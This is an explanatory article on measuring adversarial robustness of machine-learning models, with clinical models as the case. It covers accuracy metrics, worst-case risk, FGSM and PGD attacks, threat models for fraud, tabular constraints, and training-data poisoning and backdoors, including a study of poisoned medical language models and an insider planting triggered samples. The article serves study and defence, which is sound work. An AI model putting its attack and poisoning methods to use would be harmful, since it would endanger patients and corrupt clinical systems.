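# Measuring the adversarial robustness of machine-learning models, with clinical models as the test case

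## Average performance and worst-case performance

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input. Interest in it grew in the mid-2010s, after researchers found that image classifiers with excellent test results misread pictures that had been changed too slightly for a person to notice. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, list similar failures in models that process text, control robots or detect malicious software. Clinical models make a good test case because they range from one-line risk formulas to large language models, and medicine has an established practice of checking predictions against outcomes. That practice uses averages over patients, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst result that a small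 change can cause, which can be bad even when the average is good.

### What the standard metrics average over

A clinical prediction model takes facts about a patient, such as age, blood results or a scan, and returns a probability that the patient has a disease or will develop one. Developers fit the model on one group of patients and test it on others they set aside, called the held-out test set. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes internal validation, where the test patients come from the same population as the development data, from external validation, where they come from another place, period or setting. The paper's running example is ADNEX, which estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012.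 A later external validation covered 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

The simplest metric is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test cases that the model gets right. Computing it requires a decision threshold, the probability at or above which a patient counts as high risk. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model puts in the high-risk group, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model puts in the low-risk group. Reports need both because accuracy can make a poor model look good, a problem that *Machine learning for predicting emergency department visits* raises for unbalanced data. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that puts everyone in the low-risk group is 98% accurate but detects no cases. The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they do. Clinicians often use a 10% threshold for ADNEX, which means accepting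 up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each malignant tumour treated properly.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91 in the external validation. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues show that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, although clinicians following the model would then advise against extensive surgery even for women at extremely high risk. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, reveals that fault. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about one in five should have the disease. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer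 clinicians, advises against clinical use of a model with a high AUROC but poor calibration and no net benefit.

All of these metrics rest on averages. Accuracy averages over all test cases, sensitivity over those with the condition, specificity over those without it, and AUROC over pairs of patients, while calibration compares an average prediction with an average outcome. The test cases reflect the patients who happened to attend and the measurements that staff happened to record. An input that no patient in the sample produced has no effect on the result, however close it is to one that a patient did produce. In practice, these averages are often the only evidence available. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) criticises researchers for routinely applying accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC, and *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) states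 that the usual evidence for clearing a clinical decision-support system is one aggregate accuracy figure from a held-out test set.

### Expected risk and worst-case risk

The contrast is easiest to see in symbols. Let $x$ be a patient's data, $y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. If patients come from a distribution $D$, the ordinary expected error, or expected risk, is

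$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

The average loss over a held-out test set estimates expected risk. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, expected risk is the error rate, and clean accuracy is one minus that rate.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, add a single operation. They fix a set $S$ of allowed changes, for instance all changes that move no feature by more than a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, and take the largest loss within that set before averaging:

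$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Worst-case risk is the expected value, over patients, of the largest loss that an allowed change to the input can cause. The allowed changes normally include leaving the input alone, so worst-case risk is never smaller than expected risk. With a 0-or-1 loss, robust accuracy is one minus the worst-case risk, which is the share of test cases that the model gets right under every allowed change.

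The worst-case risk defined above is still an average over patients, so a model with a low value can fail badly for a few people. For this reason, Uesato and colleagues call this quantity "adversarial risk" and reserve "worst-case risk" for the largest loss over every possible input. Nobody can compute that largest loss in general, since it would take an exhaustive search and knowledge of the correct answer for every input. Staying close to a known patient removes the need to know every correct answer, provided that $\varepsilon$ is small enough for the correct answer to stay the same. This condition is important in medicine because, if a potassium value is raised far enough, the patient described by the new record needs different treatment, and a model that changes its output has not made a mistake.

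Sampling more patients improves the estimate of expected risk, but estimating worst-case risk requires searching for the worst change. Uesato and colleagues point out that a search that misses this change makes the model look safer than it is.

### Adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign method

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the model errs, although the correct answer has not changed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a cheap recipe for making one, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It starts from the gradient, a list showing for each input feature how fast the loss rises or falls as that feature increases. FGSM discards the sizes in the list, keeps the signs, and moves every feature by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

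$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

For an image, this means making each pixel slightly lighter or slightly darker, whichever hurts the model more.

Goodfellow and colleagues changed the output of GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier, by altering each pixel by no more than the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values mostly near 0 or 1, they used a far larger step of 0.25, at which people can still read the digits. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Models simpler than deep networks can be vulnerable too. Altering the images raised the error rate of logistic regression, the method behind many clinical risk scores, from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling 3s from 7s.

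### A linear risk score, worked through

Suppose a risk score is a weighted sum of 30 standardised features, each with a weight of 0.2, and a patient scores 1.0 above the decision threshold. Someone who changed only one feature would have to move it by five standard deviations to bring the patient down to the threshold.

Lowering every feature by 0.167 reduces the score by about 0.033 per feature, or $30 \times 0.2 \times 0.167 = 1.002$ in total. This puts the patient just below the threshold and flips the decision. If one of the features is systolic blood pressure, with a standard deviation of 18 mmHg, it falls by 3 mmHg.

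If a coin toss decides whether each feature goes up or down by 0.167, the changes mostly cancel. The average shift in the score is zero and its standard deviation is $0.2 \times 0.167 \times \sqrt{30}$, or about 0.18, smaller than the worst-case shift by a factor of $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$. If even one feature moves opposite to its worst-case direction, the total shift falls to 0.935 and the decision stays the same. Only one of the $2^{30}$ (about a billion) possible patterns of signs changes the decision for this patient. A tester who tried a million random patterns would almost certainly miss it and might call the score stable. For random changes to typically shift the score by 1.0, each feature would have to move by 0.91, nearly a full standard deviation.

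The general rule takes a few lines. Let the score be $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$ and let $m$ be the margin, the distance between the patient's score and the threshold. A change $\delta$ shifts the score by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. If no feature may move by more than $\varepsilon$, feature $i$ can contribute at most $\varepsilon|w_i|$ towards the threshold, and it does so when it moves the full distance in the direction set by the sign of its weight. The largest possible shift is therefore $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, and it reaches the threshold when

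$$\varepsilon^{*} = \frac{m}{\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

The smallest change per feature that flips the prediction is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights. In the example this is $1.0/6 = 0.1667$, which is why 0.167 was just enough. FGSM makes exactly the changes used in the example. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the method is exact for logistic regression, since no other change within the same per-feature limit increases the loss more.

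The worst-case performance of a linear score can therefore be computed from the patients' margins without a search, which is rarely possible for other models. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 patients, the score above classifies 900 correctly. If 300 of those 900 lie within 1.0 of the threshold, clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.167$ is 60%. If only 50 do, clean accuracy is still 90%, but robust accuracy is 85%.

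Random testing understates the danger by an amount that depends on the model's weights. The ratio of the worst-case shift to the typical random one is $\sum_i|w_i| / \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, which equals $\sqrt{30}$ when 30 features share the weight equally and 1 when one feature carries all of it. If the budget limits the straight-line length of the whole change instead of the change per feature, the ratio no longer depends on the weights. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers then withstand random noise better than adversarial changes by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. For a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is 224. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the comparison to nonlinear models.

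Goodfellow and colleagues believed that the same arithmetic explains the failures of deep networks, which they thought behave too much like linear models. A direct test in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts against this. An input and its FGSM counterpart lay on different linear pieces of the network, and the network was markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM does fool deep networks, but the linear explanation is too simple. On these networks, FGSM is only a one-step attempt to find the maximum, and stronger attacks improve on it.

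### Noise, distribution shift and missing data

People also use "robustness" for several properties that have nothing to do with an attacker. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) groups notions of robustness under eight headings, based on 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and notion of robustness extracted from 274 records. The review's text gives counts for the most and least common notions, and the other six counts can be calculated from the percentages in its supplement.

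| Notion of robustness | What varies | Combinations (of 526) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | Unintended noise, blur, rotation or compression | 142 | 27.0% |
| External data and domain shift | Population, hospital, scanner or care setting | 110 | 20.9% |
| Model specification and learning | Training choices and settings | 81 | 15.4% |
| Feature extraction and selection | Which features the model uses, and how reliably software extracts them | 60 | 11.4% |
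| Label noise | Errors in the recorded answers | 57 | 10.8% |
| Adversarial attacks | Deliberate changes meant to alter the prediction | 40 | 7.6% |
| Missing data | Absent parts of the input | 21 | 4.0% |
| Imbalanced data | Rarity of one outcome | 15 | 2.9% |

(Bellibatlu and colleagues cite the review as evidence that input-perturbation stability is among the least tested notions. Its counts show the reverse.)

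A noise test replaces the maximum over $\delta$ in the worst-case risk formula with a second average, over random values of $\delta$. As long as the noise stays inside the allowed set, worst-case risk is at least as large as the risk under noise, so a model with low worst-case risk also has low risk under noise of the same size. The reverse does not hold, as the 30-feature score showed and as Goodfellow and colleagues found by experiment. They trained a network on FGSM examples, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same maximum size instead, the error rate on FGSM examples was still 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

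Distribution shift is a difference, possibly unintended, between development data and deployment data. It replaces $D$ with another distribution without altering individual inputs. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* that an attacker can also cause a shift, but hospitals have plenty of ordinary causes. The best-known case, which involved no attacker, is the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm for a life-threatening reaction to infection that had passed internal benchmarks. Bellibatlu and colleagues recount an external validation on 38,455 hospitalisations in which its AUROC was 0.63 and it missed 67% of sepsis cases. The vendor later revised the model. A test with small worst-case changes would not have replaced that validation, because a new hospital can differ by far more than $\varepsilon$ and can also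 differ in the link between symptoms and disease. Hekler and Buettner regard validation at several sites as the gold standard, with artificially corrupted data as a stopgap.

Part of $x$ may be missing, sometimes at random and sometimes because a doctor saw no reason to order the test. Here too, researchers usually measure how much average performance drops as more inputs go missing.

Balendran and colleagues found that adversarial attacks had been tested only on deep-learning models, where they made up 15% of the combinations, and mostly on images. No linear risk score in their sample had been tested this way, although linear scores are also vulnerable and their worst case is the easiest to compute. The count of 40 is probably somewhat low, because the search ended in March 2023, relied mainly on the words "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", and excluded papers that only proposed a new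 attack.

The review also states that adversarial examples do not occur in real clinical settings, since the people who make them are usually developing or validating a model. That is a fair description of the studies it covers, but it leaves open whether anyone in a health system has both a reason and the means to alter an input. The worst-case risk depends entirely on which changes such a person could make.

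## Which attackers and which changes a test assumes

A model's robust accuracy might be 85% when an attacker can change each blood result by up to 1%, and 20% when the attacker can also rewrite the diagnosis codes. A robustness figure is therefore meaningless without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, add that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For example, a claim that sets no limits on the attacker is easy to refute because the attacker could replace a patient's scan with someone else's.

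### Goal, knowledge, capability and timing

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wants. Clinical attackers will often want only one kind of error. A clinic that earns money from removing moles gains when a classifier calls benign moles malignant, but not when it calls malignant moles benign. Robust accuracy counts both errors, so specificity under attack, the share of benign moles that the model still calls benign, is a more useful measure of robustness to this clinic. Other attackers may want to disrupt a service or extract private data rather than cause a wrong answer. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes both aims, but robust accuracy does not measure how well a model resists either.

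White-box attackers know everything about the model, and black-box attackers know little or nothing. NIST places grey-box attackers between the two; they might know the architecture but not the parameters. Researchers disagree about which attacker to assume. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which tells the defender to assume that the attacker knows how the system works. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, reply that outsiders will rarely have access to a particular hospital's model and data. White-box testing is still the safer basis for a claim of robustness, because a model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack within the same budget. A good black-box result may stop holding if an employee leaks the model.

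An attacker's capability is what they can access or alter. NIST's list includes the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs at the time of use, and the ability to query the model and read its answers. These capabilities determine when the attacker can act. An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model, while a poisoning attack alters the data or the model during training. A backdoor attack does both, by planting a pattern in the training data and later adding the same pattern to an input to trigger the error.

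### Three medical image classifiers

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) argued in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that medicine was unusually exposed to evasion attacks. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, on public medical data to build three classifiers modelled on well-known systems. The classifiers were built to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin.

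Their first attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the FGSM step and pulls the image back inside the budget each time. They ran 20 steps with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, and people could not see the changes. The second attack pasted onto the image a visible patch that they had optimised to work on any image, in any position. As a control, they pasted in patches made from ordinary images that the model had assigned most confidently to the wrong class. For the black-box versions, they computed the attack on a separately trained network with the same architecture and showed the altered images to the target model.

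The table gives accuracy, with AUROC in brackets.

| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) |
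| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.37% (0.000) |

An AUROC of 0.000 means that the model scored practically every altered image of a diseased patient below every altered image of a healthy one. On chest X-rays, the ordinary patches left accuracy at 92.1% while AUROC fell almost to chance, probably because few test images showed a collapsed lung.

The zeros come from tests of three models, none of which had any defence. The black-box attacker knew a good deal about the target, including its architecture, and Ghamizi and colleagues list the study's attacks as white-box and grey-box. Finlayson and colleagues thought real attackers could benefit from similar knowledge, since most successful medical image models at the time were adapted from one of a few public networks.

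### Who would gain, and whether they have easier ways

The proposed motive for attacking clinical models is money. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and Finlayson and colleagues cite one estimate that put medical fraud as high as $272 billion in 2011. They expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm a diagnosis before they would pay. A dishonest dermatologist could then add noise to photographs of borderline moles to justify surgery. A drug company could alter scans to make tumours appear to shrink in a trial. Insurers could also add noise to mildly positive retinal images to avoid paying for operations. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* names drug companies and health-care providers among those who might manipulate language models for similar reasons.

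*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, tied the argument to existing billing practices. Some providers "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. Other adjustments are harder to condemn. Insurers would probably refuse a claim for metabolic syndrome in a patient with obesity, so the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors to bill instead for the component diseases the patient did have, such as high blood pressure.

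Matthew Lungren, a radiologist at Stanford, found the scenarios far-fetched. "There are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system," he said in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019). Someone who can edit a scan can often send in another patient's scan instead, or change the report or the bill. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argue more generally in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that if an attacker can reach the goal more easily without causing a labelling error, a test of labelling errors may miss what matters for the system's security.

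Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued that an insurer could catch a swapped scan by checking whether it matches the patient's earlier images, since retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. Adversarial noise leaves the identifying features in place. They therefore expected fraudsters to swap images first and turn to noise once insurers began to check identities.

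This reply holds only while the insurer checks whose image it is but not whether the file has changed. Both papers also propose that imaging devices store a hash, a digital fingerprint of the file, at the moment of capture. Comparing hashes would expose added noise as readily as a swapped file, so invisible noise would no longer be the fraudster's best option. A patch stuck to the camera lens would get past the hash, because it alters the image before the device records it, but anyone who looked at the picture could see the patch. In his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson answers "Nowhere close!" to the question of whether adversarial attacks are the biggest concern about machine learning in health care.

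Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objected that some "attacks" look just like the workarounds staff use to correct a system's mistakes, so suppressing them could do harm. In an example from the *Science* article, a doctor words a record so that an insurer's algorithm approves an opioid for a patient who badly needs it. If the algorithm's first answer was wrong and the rewording corrected it, the new record is not an adversarial example, but a tester who counts every changed output as a successful attack would treat it as one.

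There is little evidence of real attacks. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found sophisticated adversarial attacks in health care, although cruder manipulation of billing algorithms was very common. Abtahi (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, builds eight attack scenarios and states that none is a documented incident. Neither work, nor the review by Balendran and colleagues, describes a confirmed adversarial attack on a clinical model in use. Undetected attacks would not appear in this literature, but for now the field's threat models are based on incentives and laboratory demonstrations.

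### The norm-bounded change and four hard cases

Most tests use a norm-bounded change. The tester picks a measure of distance $\mathcal{D}$ and a limit $\varepsilon$, then allows every altered version $x'$ of the input $x$ with $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \varepsilon$. Three common distances are the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single feature, the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the straight-line length of the whole change, and the $\ell_0$ norm, which is the number of features that change. Tests using any of these distances assume that a small change does not alter the correct answer.

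The assumption that a small change leaves the correct answer unchanged is hard to apply when the change hides a real lesion. *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, a 2018 study, investigated a neural network that adds signs of cancer to breast X-rays or removes them. Suppose an image has 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and an attacker paints out a lesion of 20 by 20 pixels by changing each of them by 0.3. The $\ell_2$ size of the change is $0.3 \times \sqrt{400} = 6$. Invisible noise of 0.02 on every pixel has an $\ell_2$ size of $0.02 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 20$, so erasing the lesion is the smaller change by this measure. By the $\ell_\infty$ norm it is the larger, at 0.3 against 0.02. The correct answer is also unclear. The patient still has cancer, so a test that uses biopsy results as the reference would count a negative prediction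 as an error, but the image no longer contains the evidence and a radiologist could miss the cancer too.

If a patient's blood pressure is 100/88 mmHg and the standard deviations are 18 for the upper value and 12 for the lower, a budget of half a standard deviation per feature allows a change to 91/94. Each number is ordinary by itself, but the lower value now exceeds the upper one, which is impossible in a living patient. This record belongs in the test only if the hospital's software accepts such entries, because otherwise the attack cannot happen. If the software does accept them, an attacker could submit the record deliberately, or a nurse could enter it through a typing error.

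An $\ell_\infty$ budget can't separate harmless swaps of diagnosis codes from swaps that change the diagnosis. A model usually receives each code as a column that holds 1 if the patient has the code and 0 if not, so swapping one code for another changes two columns by 1 each. A budget below 1 therefore rules out every swap, and a budget of 1 allows them all. Replacing one code for high blood pressure with an equivalent code counts the same as replacing it with a code for melanoma. Telling these swaps apart requires a list of equivalent codes, drawn up by someone who knows what the codes mean. *RISED* includes encoding tests for harmless changes like the first swap.

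A wholly fabricated scan has no original $x$ from which to measure a distance and no real patient against whom to check the system's answer, so robust accuracy is undefined. A tester can instead measure how often the system accepts fabricated scans as genuine. Whether radiologists spot them is a separate question.

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what the altered input must still achieve, which is a better starting point than its distance from the original. Their own examples come from outside medicine, so the table illustrates the categories with clinical ones.

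| Type of input | What the attacker may do | Clinical illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Alter a given input so that nobody can tell it from the original | Faint noise on a scan that an auditor will compare with the stored copy |
| Content-preserving change | Alter a given input in any way that keeps its content | A mole photographed at an unusual angle |
| Non-suspicious input | Supply anything that looks real | A fabricated X-ray |
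| Content-constrained input | Supply anything that carries a required content | Any claim that includes one particular operation |
| Unconstrained input | Supply anything at all | A file that no person will ever open |

Norm-bounded tests stand in for the first row but fit the other rows poorly. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded threat model is highly limited, but defend it as a useful exercise because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly also fail against a more realistic attacker. This argument is reasonable for images, where an attacker with the file can set each pixel to any value. In a table of patient data, many small changes may be impossible, so testers need to check that the change that caused a failure is possible before drawing the same conclusion.

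### Why tabular records need constraints

The columns of a clinical table have fixed types and depend on one another. A count of pregnancies is a whole number, a patient has one blood group, and body mass index follows from height and weight. Attacks designed for images do not enforce these constraints. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can distort a result. Its open-source tool, AURORA, discounts attacks whose altered records are far from the originals.

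AURORA first computes a distance $d$ between the original and altered records, combining the Euclidean distance for scaled numerical columns with a count of the changed category columns. It then sets a threshold

$$T = 2C + \sum_{j} \left|\operatorname{median}(X_j)\right|,$$

where $C$ is the number of categorical features and the sum runs over the numerical ones. The 2 is there because moving from one category to another changes two columns. When $d$ exceeds $T$, AURORA adds a further penalty to $d$ for each invalid entry, such as a patient with two blood groups. Finally, it multiplies the attack's result by a weight:

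$$w(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & d \le T \\[2pt] 1 - 0.9\,\dfrac{d-T}{T} & T < d \le 2T \\[8pt] \dfrac{T}{20\,(d - 1.5\,T)} & d > 2T. \end{cases}$$

An attack within the threshold has full weight. At twice the threshold, its weight is a tenth of that, and beyond that point the weight continues to fall towards zero but never reaches it.

Silva and colleagues tried this on a model that detects intrusions in network traffic. The model used two numerical and two categorical features and classified 99.3% of 1,000 sampled records correctly. HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the model's predicted labels, changed 81.8% of the predictions when run without constraints. This figure includes predictions that were wrong before the attack, so it is not an attack success rate. Many of the altered records were invalid, with values as high as 247,739 in columns that can hold only 0 or 1. Their typical distance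 was 147, against a threshold of 4.03. The resulting weight was about 0.0014, which reduced the 81.8% to 0.12%. A version of the same attack that produced valid records changed 42.9% of the predictions, and the weighting did not reduce that figure.

The discount stops invalid attacks from exaggerating a model's weakness, but it can also make a weak model look strong. AURORA combines its measures into a score from 0 to 100. With the unconstrained attacks, the model's worst-case score was 73, which counts as "robust" in AURORA. With the constrained attacks and A2PM, a method that uses the distribution of the clean data, the score was 13, or "not robust". A2PM alone cut accuracy to 11.3% with records that needed no discount. Silva and colleagues warn that the higher score reflects unsuitable attacks and should not reassure anyone. A sound test searches among valid records from the start, because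 discounting an invalid attack afterwards cannot reveal a valid one that the search missed.

The threshold also has weaknesses that would be serious in medicine. About 4.00 of the 4.03 came from the two categorical features, so an attacker could change both freely. In a patient table, the same rule would let an attacker change a man with prostate cancer into a woman with prostate cancer, and the altered record would still count at full weight. Silva and colleagues don't include rules that link features, which they leave to future work. The numerical part uses each feature's typical value, which doesn't reflect how much the feature varies or how precisely a laboratory can measure it. A clinical version would need limits set by people who know the measurements.

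Limits on how much each record can change miss attacks in which small distortions accumulate. *The Ontological Attack Surface* (2026), a preprint on coded medical records, describes a simulation with 1,000 synthetic patients in which a slow, persistent distortion raised total error from a baseline of 0.31 to 2.94, while a single large injection raised it only to 0.39. The simulation included a feedback loop, which a test of one record at a time leaves out.

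### The case for threat models specific to chest X-rays

Most of these validity problems don't apply to images, but Ghamizi and colleagues argue that the standard threat model still fits chest X-rays poorly. A photograph in a typical benchmark has one main subject, whereas one X-ray can show several diseases. Radiologists disagree about what they see, so the correct label may be uncertain even without an attack. Some errors also matter more than others, since confusing two diseases that need the same treatment does less harm than confusing two that need different treatments.

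A review of 16 peer-reviewed papers found that nine reduced the task to a choice between two classes, and all 16 used a single chest X-ray dataset. Only five gave the attacker less than full access, and only two tested strong defences.

Ghamizi and colleagues then ran PGD attacks on models covering 18 diseases. They replaced ordinary robust accuracy with "k-robust accuracy", the overlap between the model's $k$ most probable diseases and the $k$ most probable true ones. With $k = 1$ and a budget of 1/255 per pixel, the model trained on a public dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 13.78%, and the model trained on CheXpert, another public dataset, scored 1.62%. They also designed a risk-based attack, which pushes the model towards diseases that rarely occur with the one it first predicted. This attack lowered the NIH model's score to about 3%.

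The drop is better evidence that the first attack was too weak than it is for Ghamizi and colleagues' view that the choice of threat model changes the verdict. Any image that makes the model name a wrong disease in the risk-based attack would also count as a success for an untargeted attack with the same budget, so a thorough untargeted search should have done at least as well. In one comparison, measured robust accuracy also rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as the budget grew, which cannot happen to the true value, because a larger budget includes every smaller change. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that 25 steps were too few. Their conclusion that earlier reports of 100% attack success were "far from true" is therefore unreliable.

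The argument for domain-specific goals holds without those numbers. A hospital has good reason to want to know how easily someone can make a model report a collapsed lung as normal, and an average over 18 diseases doesn't measure that. But how rarely two diseases occur together is only a rough guide to the danger of confusing them, because they may still call for the same treatment. Clinicians would have to rank the errors themselves.

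### Poisoned training data

Every test described so far alters the model's inputs and leaves the model fixed. Poisoning alters the parameters $\theta$ through the training data, so patients can send ordinary inputs and receive harmful answers. A model's robust accuracy at a given $\varepsilon$ does not measure how easily someone could have corrupted its training.

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular dataset for training language models, according to PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government's patient-safety site. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data and that harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. The review does not specify whether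 this increase is relative or in percentage points. The poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks.

The unchanged scores are the important result for measurement. A benchmark averages over a fixed set of questions, so false statements about a few medical topics barely move the average if few questions cover those topics. The harm appeared when the researchers tested for it directly. A tester who doesn't know which topics an attacker chose has to guess, and an unchanged benchmark score gives almost no help.

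Backdoors are even harder to find with an ordinary held-out test set, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears and the test set contains no triggers. In Abtahi's threat model, the attacker is an insider, such as a radiology technician, who can add images to the training data as part of the job but has no access to the model or its code. Drawing on 41 security studies, he reports that 100 to 500 poisoned samples were often enough for an attack to work, with success rates typically of 60% or more. These rates are percentages of the inputs that carry the trigger, not of all patients, and many of the experiments used general image or text benchmarks.

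Abtahi also concludes that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data. If so, stating a poisoning budget as a percentage is misleading. The technician does the same amount of work to poison 250 images whether they make up 2.5% of a collection of 10,000 or 0.025% of a collection of a million. Alber and colleagues' 0.001% has the same ambiguity, since it amounts to a million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) in a corpus of 100 billion. A report of a poisoning test should include the count as well as the share, and identify who could have inserted that much data.

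## Accuracy under attack and how strong the attack must be

A threat model defines what the attacker can change. A tester runs attacks within those limits and counts the cases that the machine-learning model still gets right. Researchers divide that count by different totals, so one experiment can produce several percentages.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right, and an attack turns 450 of those answers into errors.

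| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |
| Robust accuracy, as estimated by this attack | 450 / 1,000 | 45% |
| Attack success rate | 450 / 900 | 50% |
| Error under attack | 550 / 1,000 | 55% |

The 55% error under attack includes 100 cases that the model got wrong before the attack. If clean accuracy is $A$ and the attack success rate is $s$, accuracy under attack is $A(1-s)$ and error under attack is $1-A(1-s)$. An attack that does nothing has a success rate of 0%, but the error under attack is still 10%.

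Researchers define "attack success rate" differently. Carlini and colleagues note that some require the model to have been right before the attack, while others do not. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) counts every wrong answer after the attack and divides by all cases, which would give 55% here. Other researchers count any changed prediction, including a change from one wrong answer to another.

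Even with the stricter definition, ranking models by attack success rate can be misleading. Suppose a second model classifies 600 of 1,000 cases correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify 180 of those 600. The success rate is 30%, which looks better than the first model's 50%, but the second model's robust accuracy is 42%, which is lower than the first model's.

Robust accuracy is as misleading as clean accuracy when a disease is rare. A model that labels everyone low-risk keeps its high accuracy under any attack because its output never changes, but it misses every patient who has the disease. Robustness tests of clinical models should therefore also measure sensitivity and specificity under attack.

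### Projected gradient descent, step by step

PGD, which repeats the FGSM step within the budget, is the usual starting point for a white-box test. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, each step computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big),$$

where $x^t$ is the altered input after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ (the projection) returns any feature that has left the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. The procedure is as follows:

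1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every feature by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the budget and into the range of valid values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 20 to 1,000 times.
6. Start again from other random points, and count the case as an error if any run succeeds.

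If a pixel has a value of 0.50 and the budget is 0.03, the pixel must stay between 0.47 and 0.53. With a random start at 0.515, a step of 0.01 and a positive gradient, PGD first moves the pixel to 0.525. A second step in the same direction takes it to 0.535, and the projection returns it to 0.53. The other pixels have also changed by then, so the gradient may have turned negative, in which case PGD moves the pixel back to 0.52. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image. If that gradient is positive, FGSM moves the pixel to 0.53 in a single step and leaves it there.

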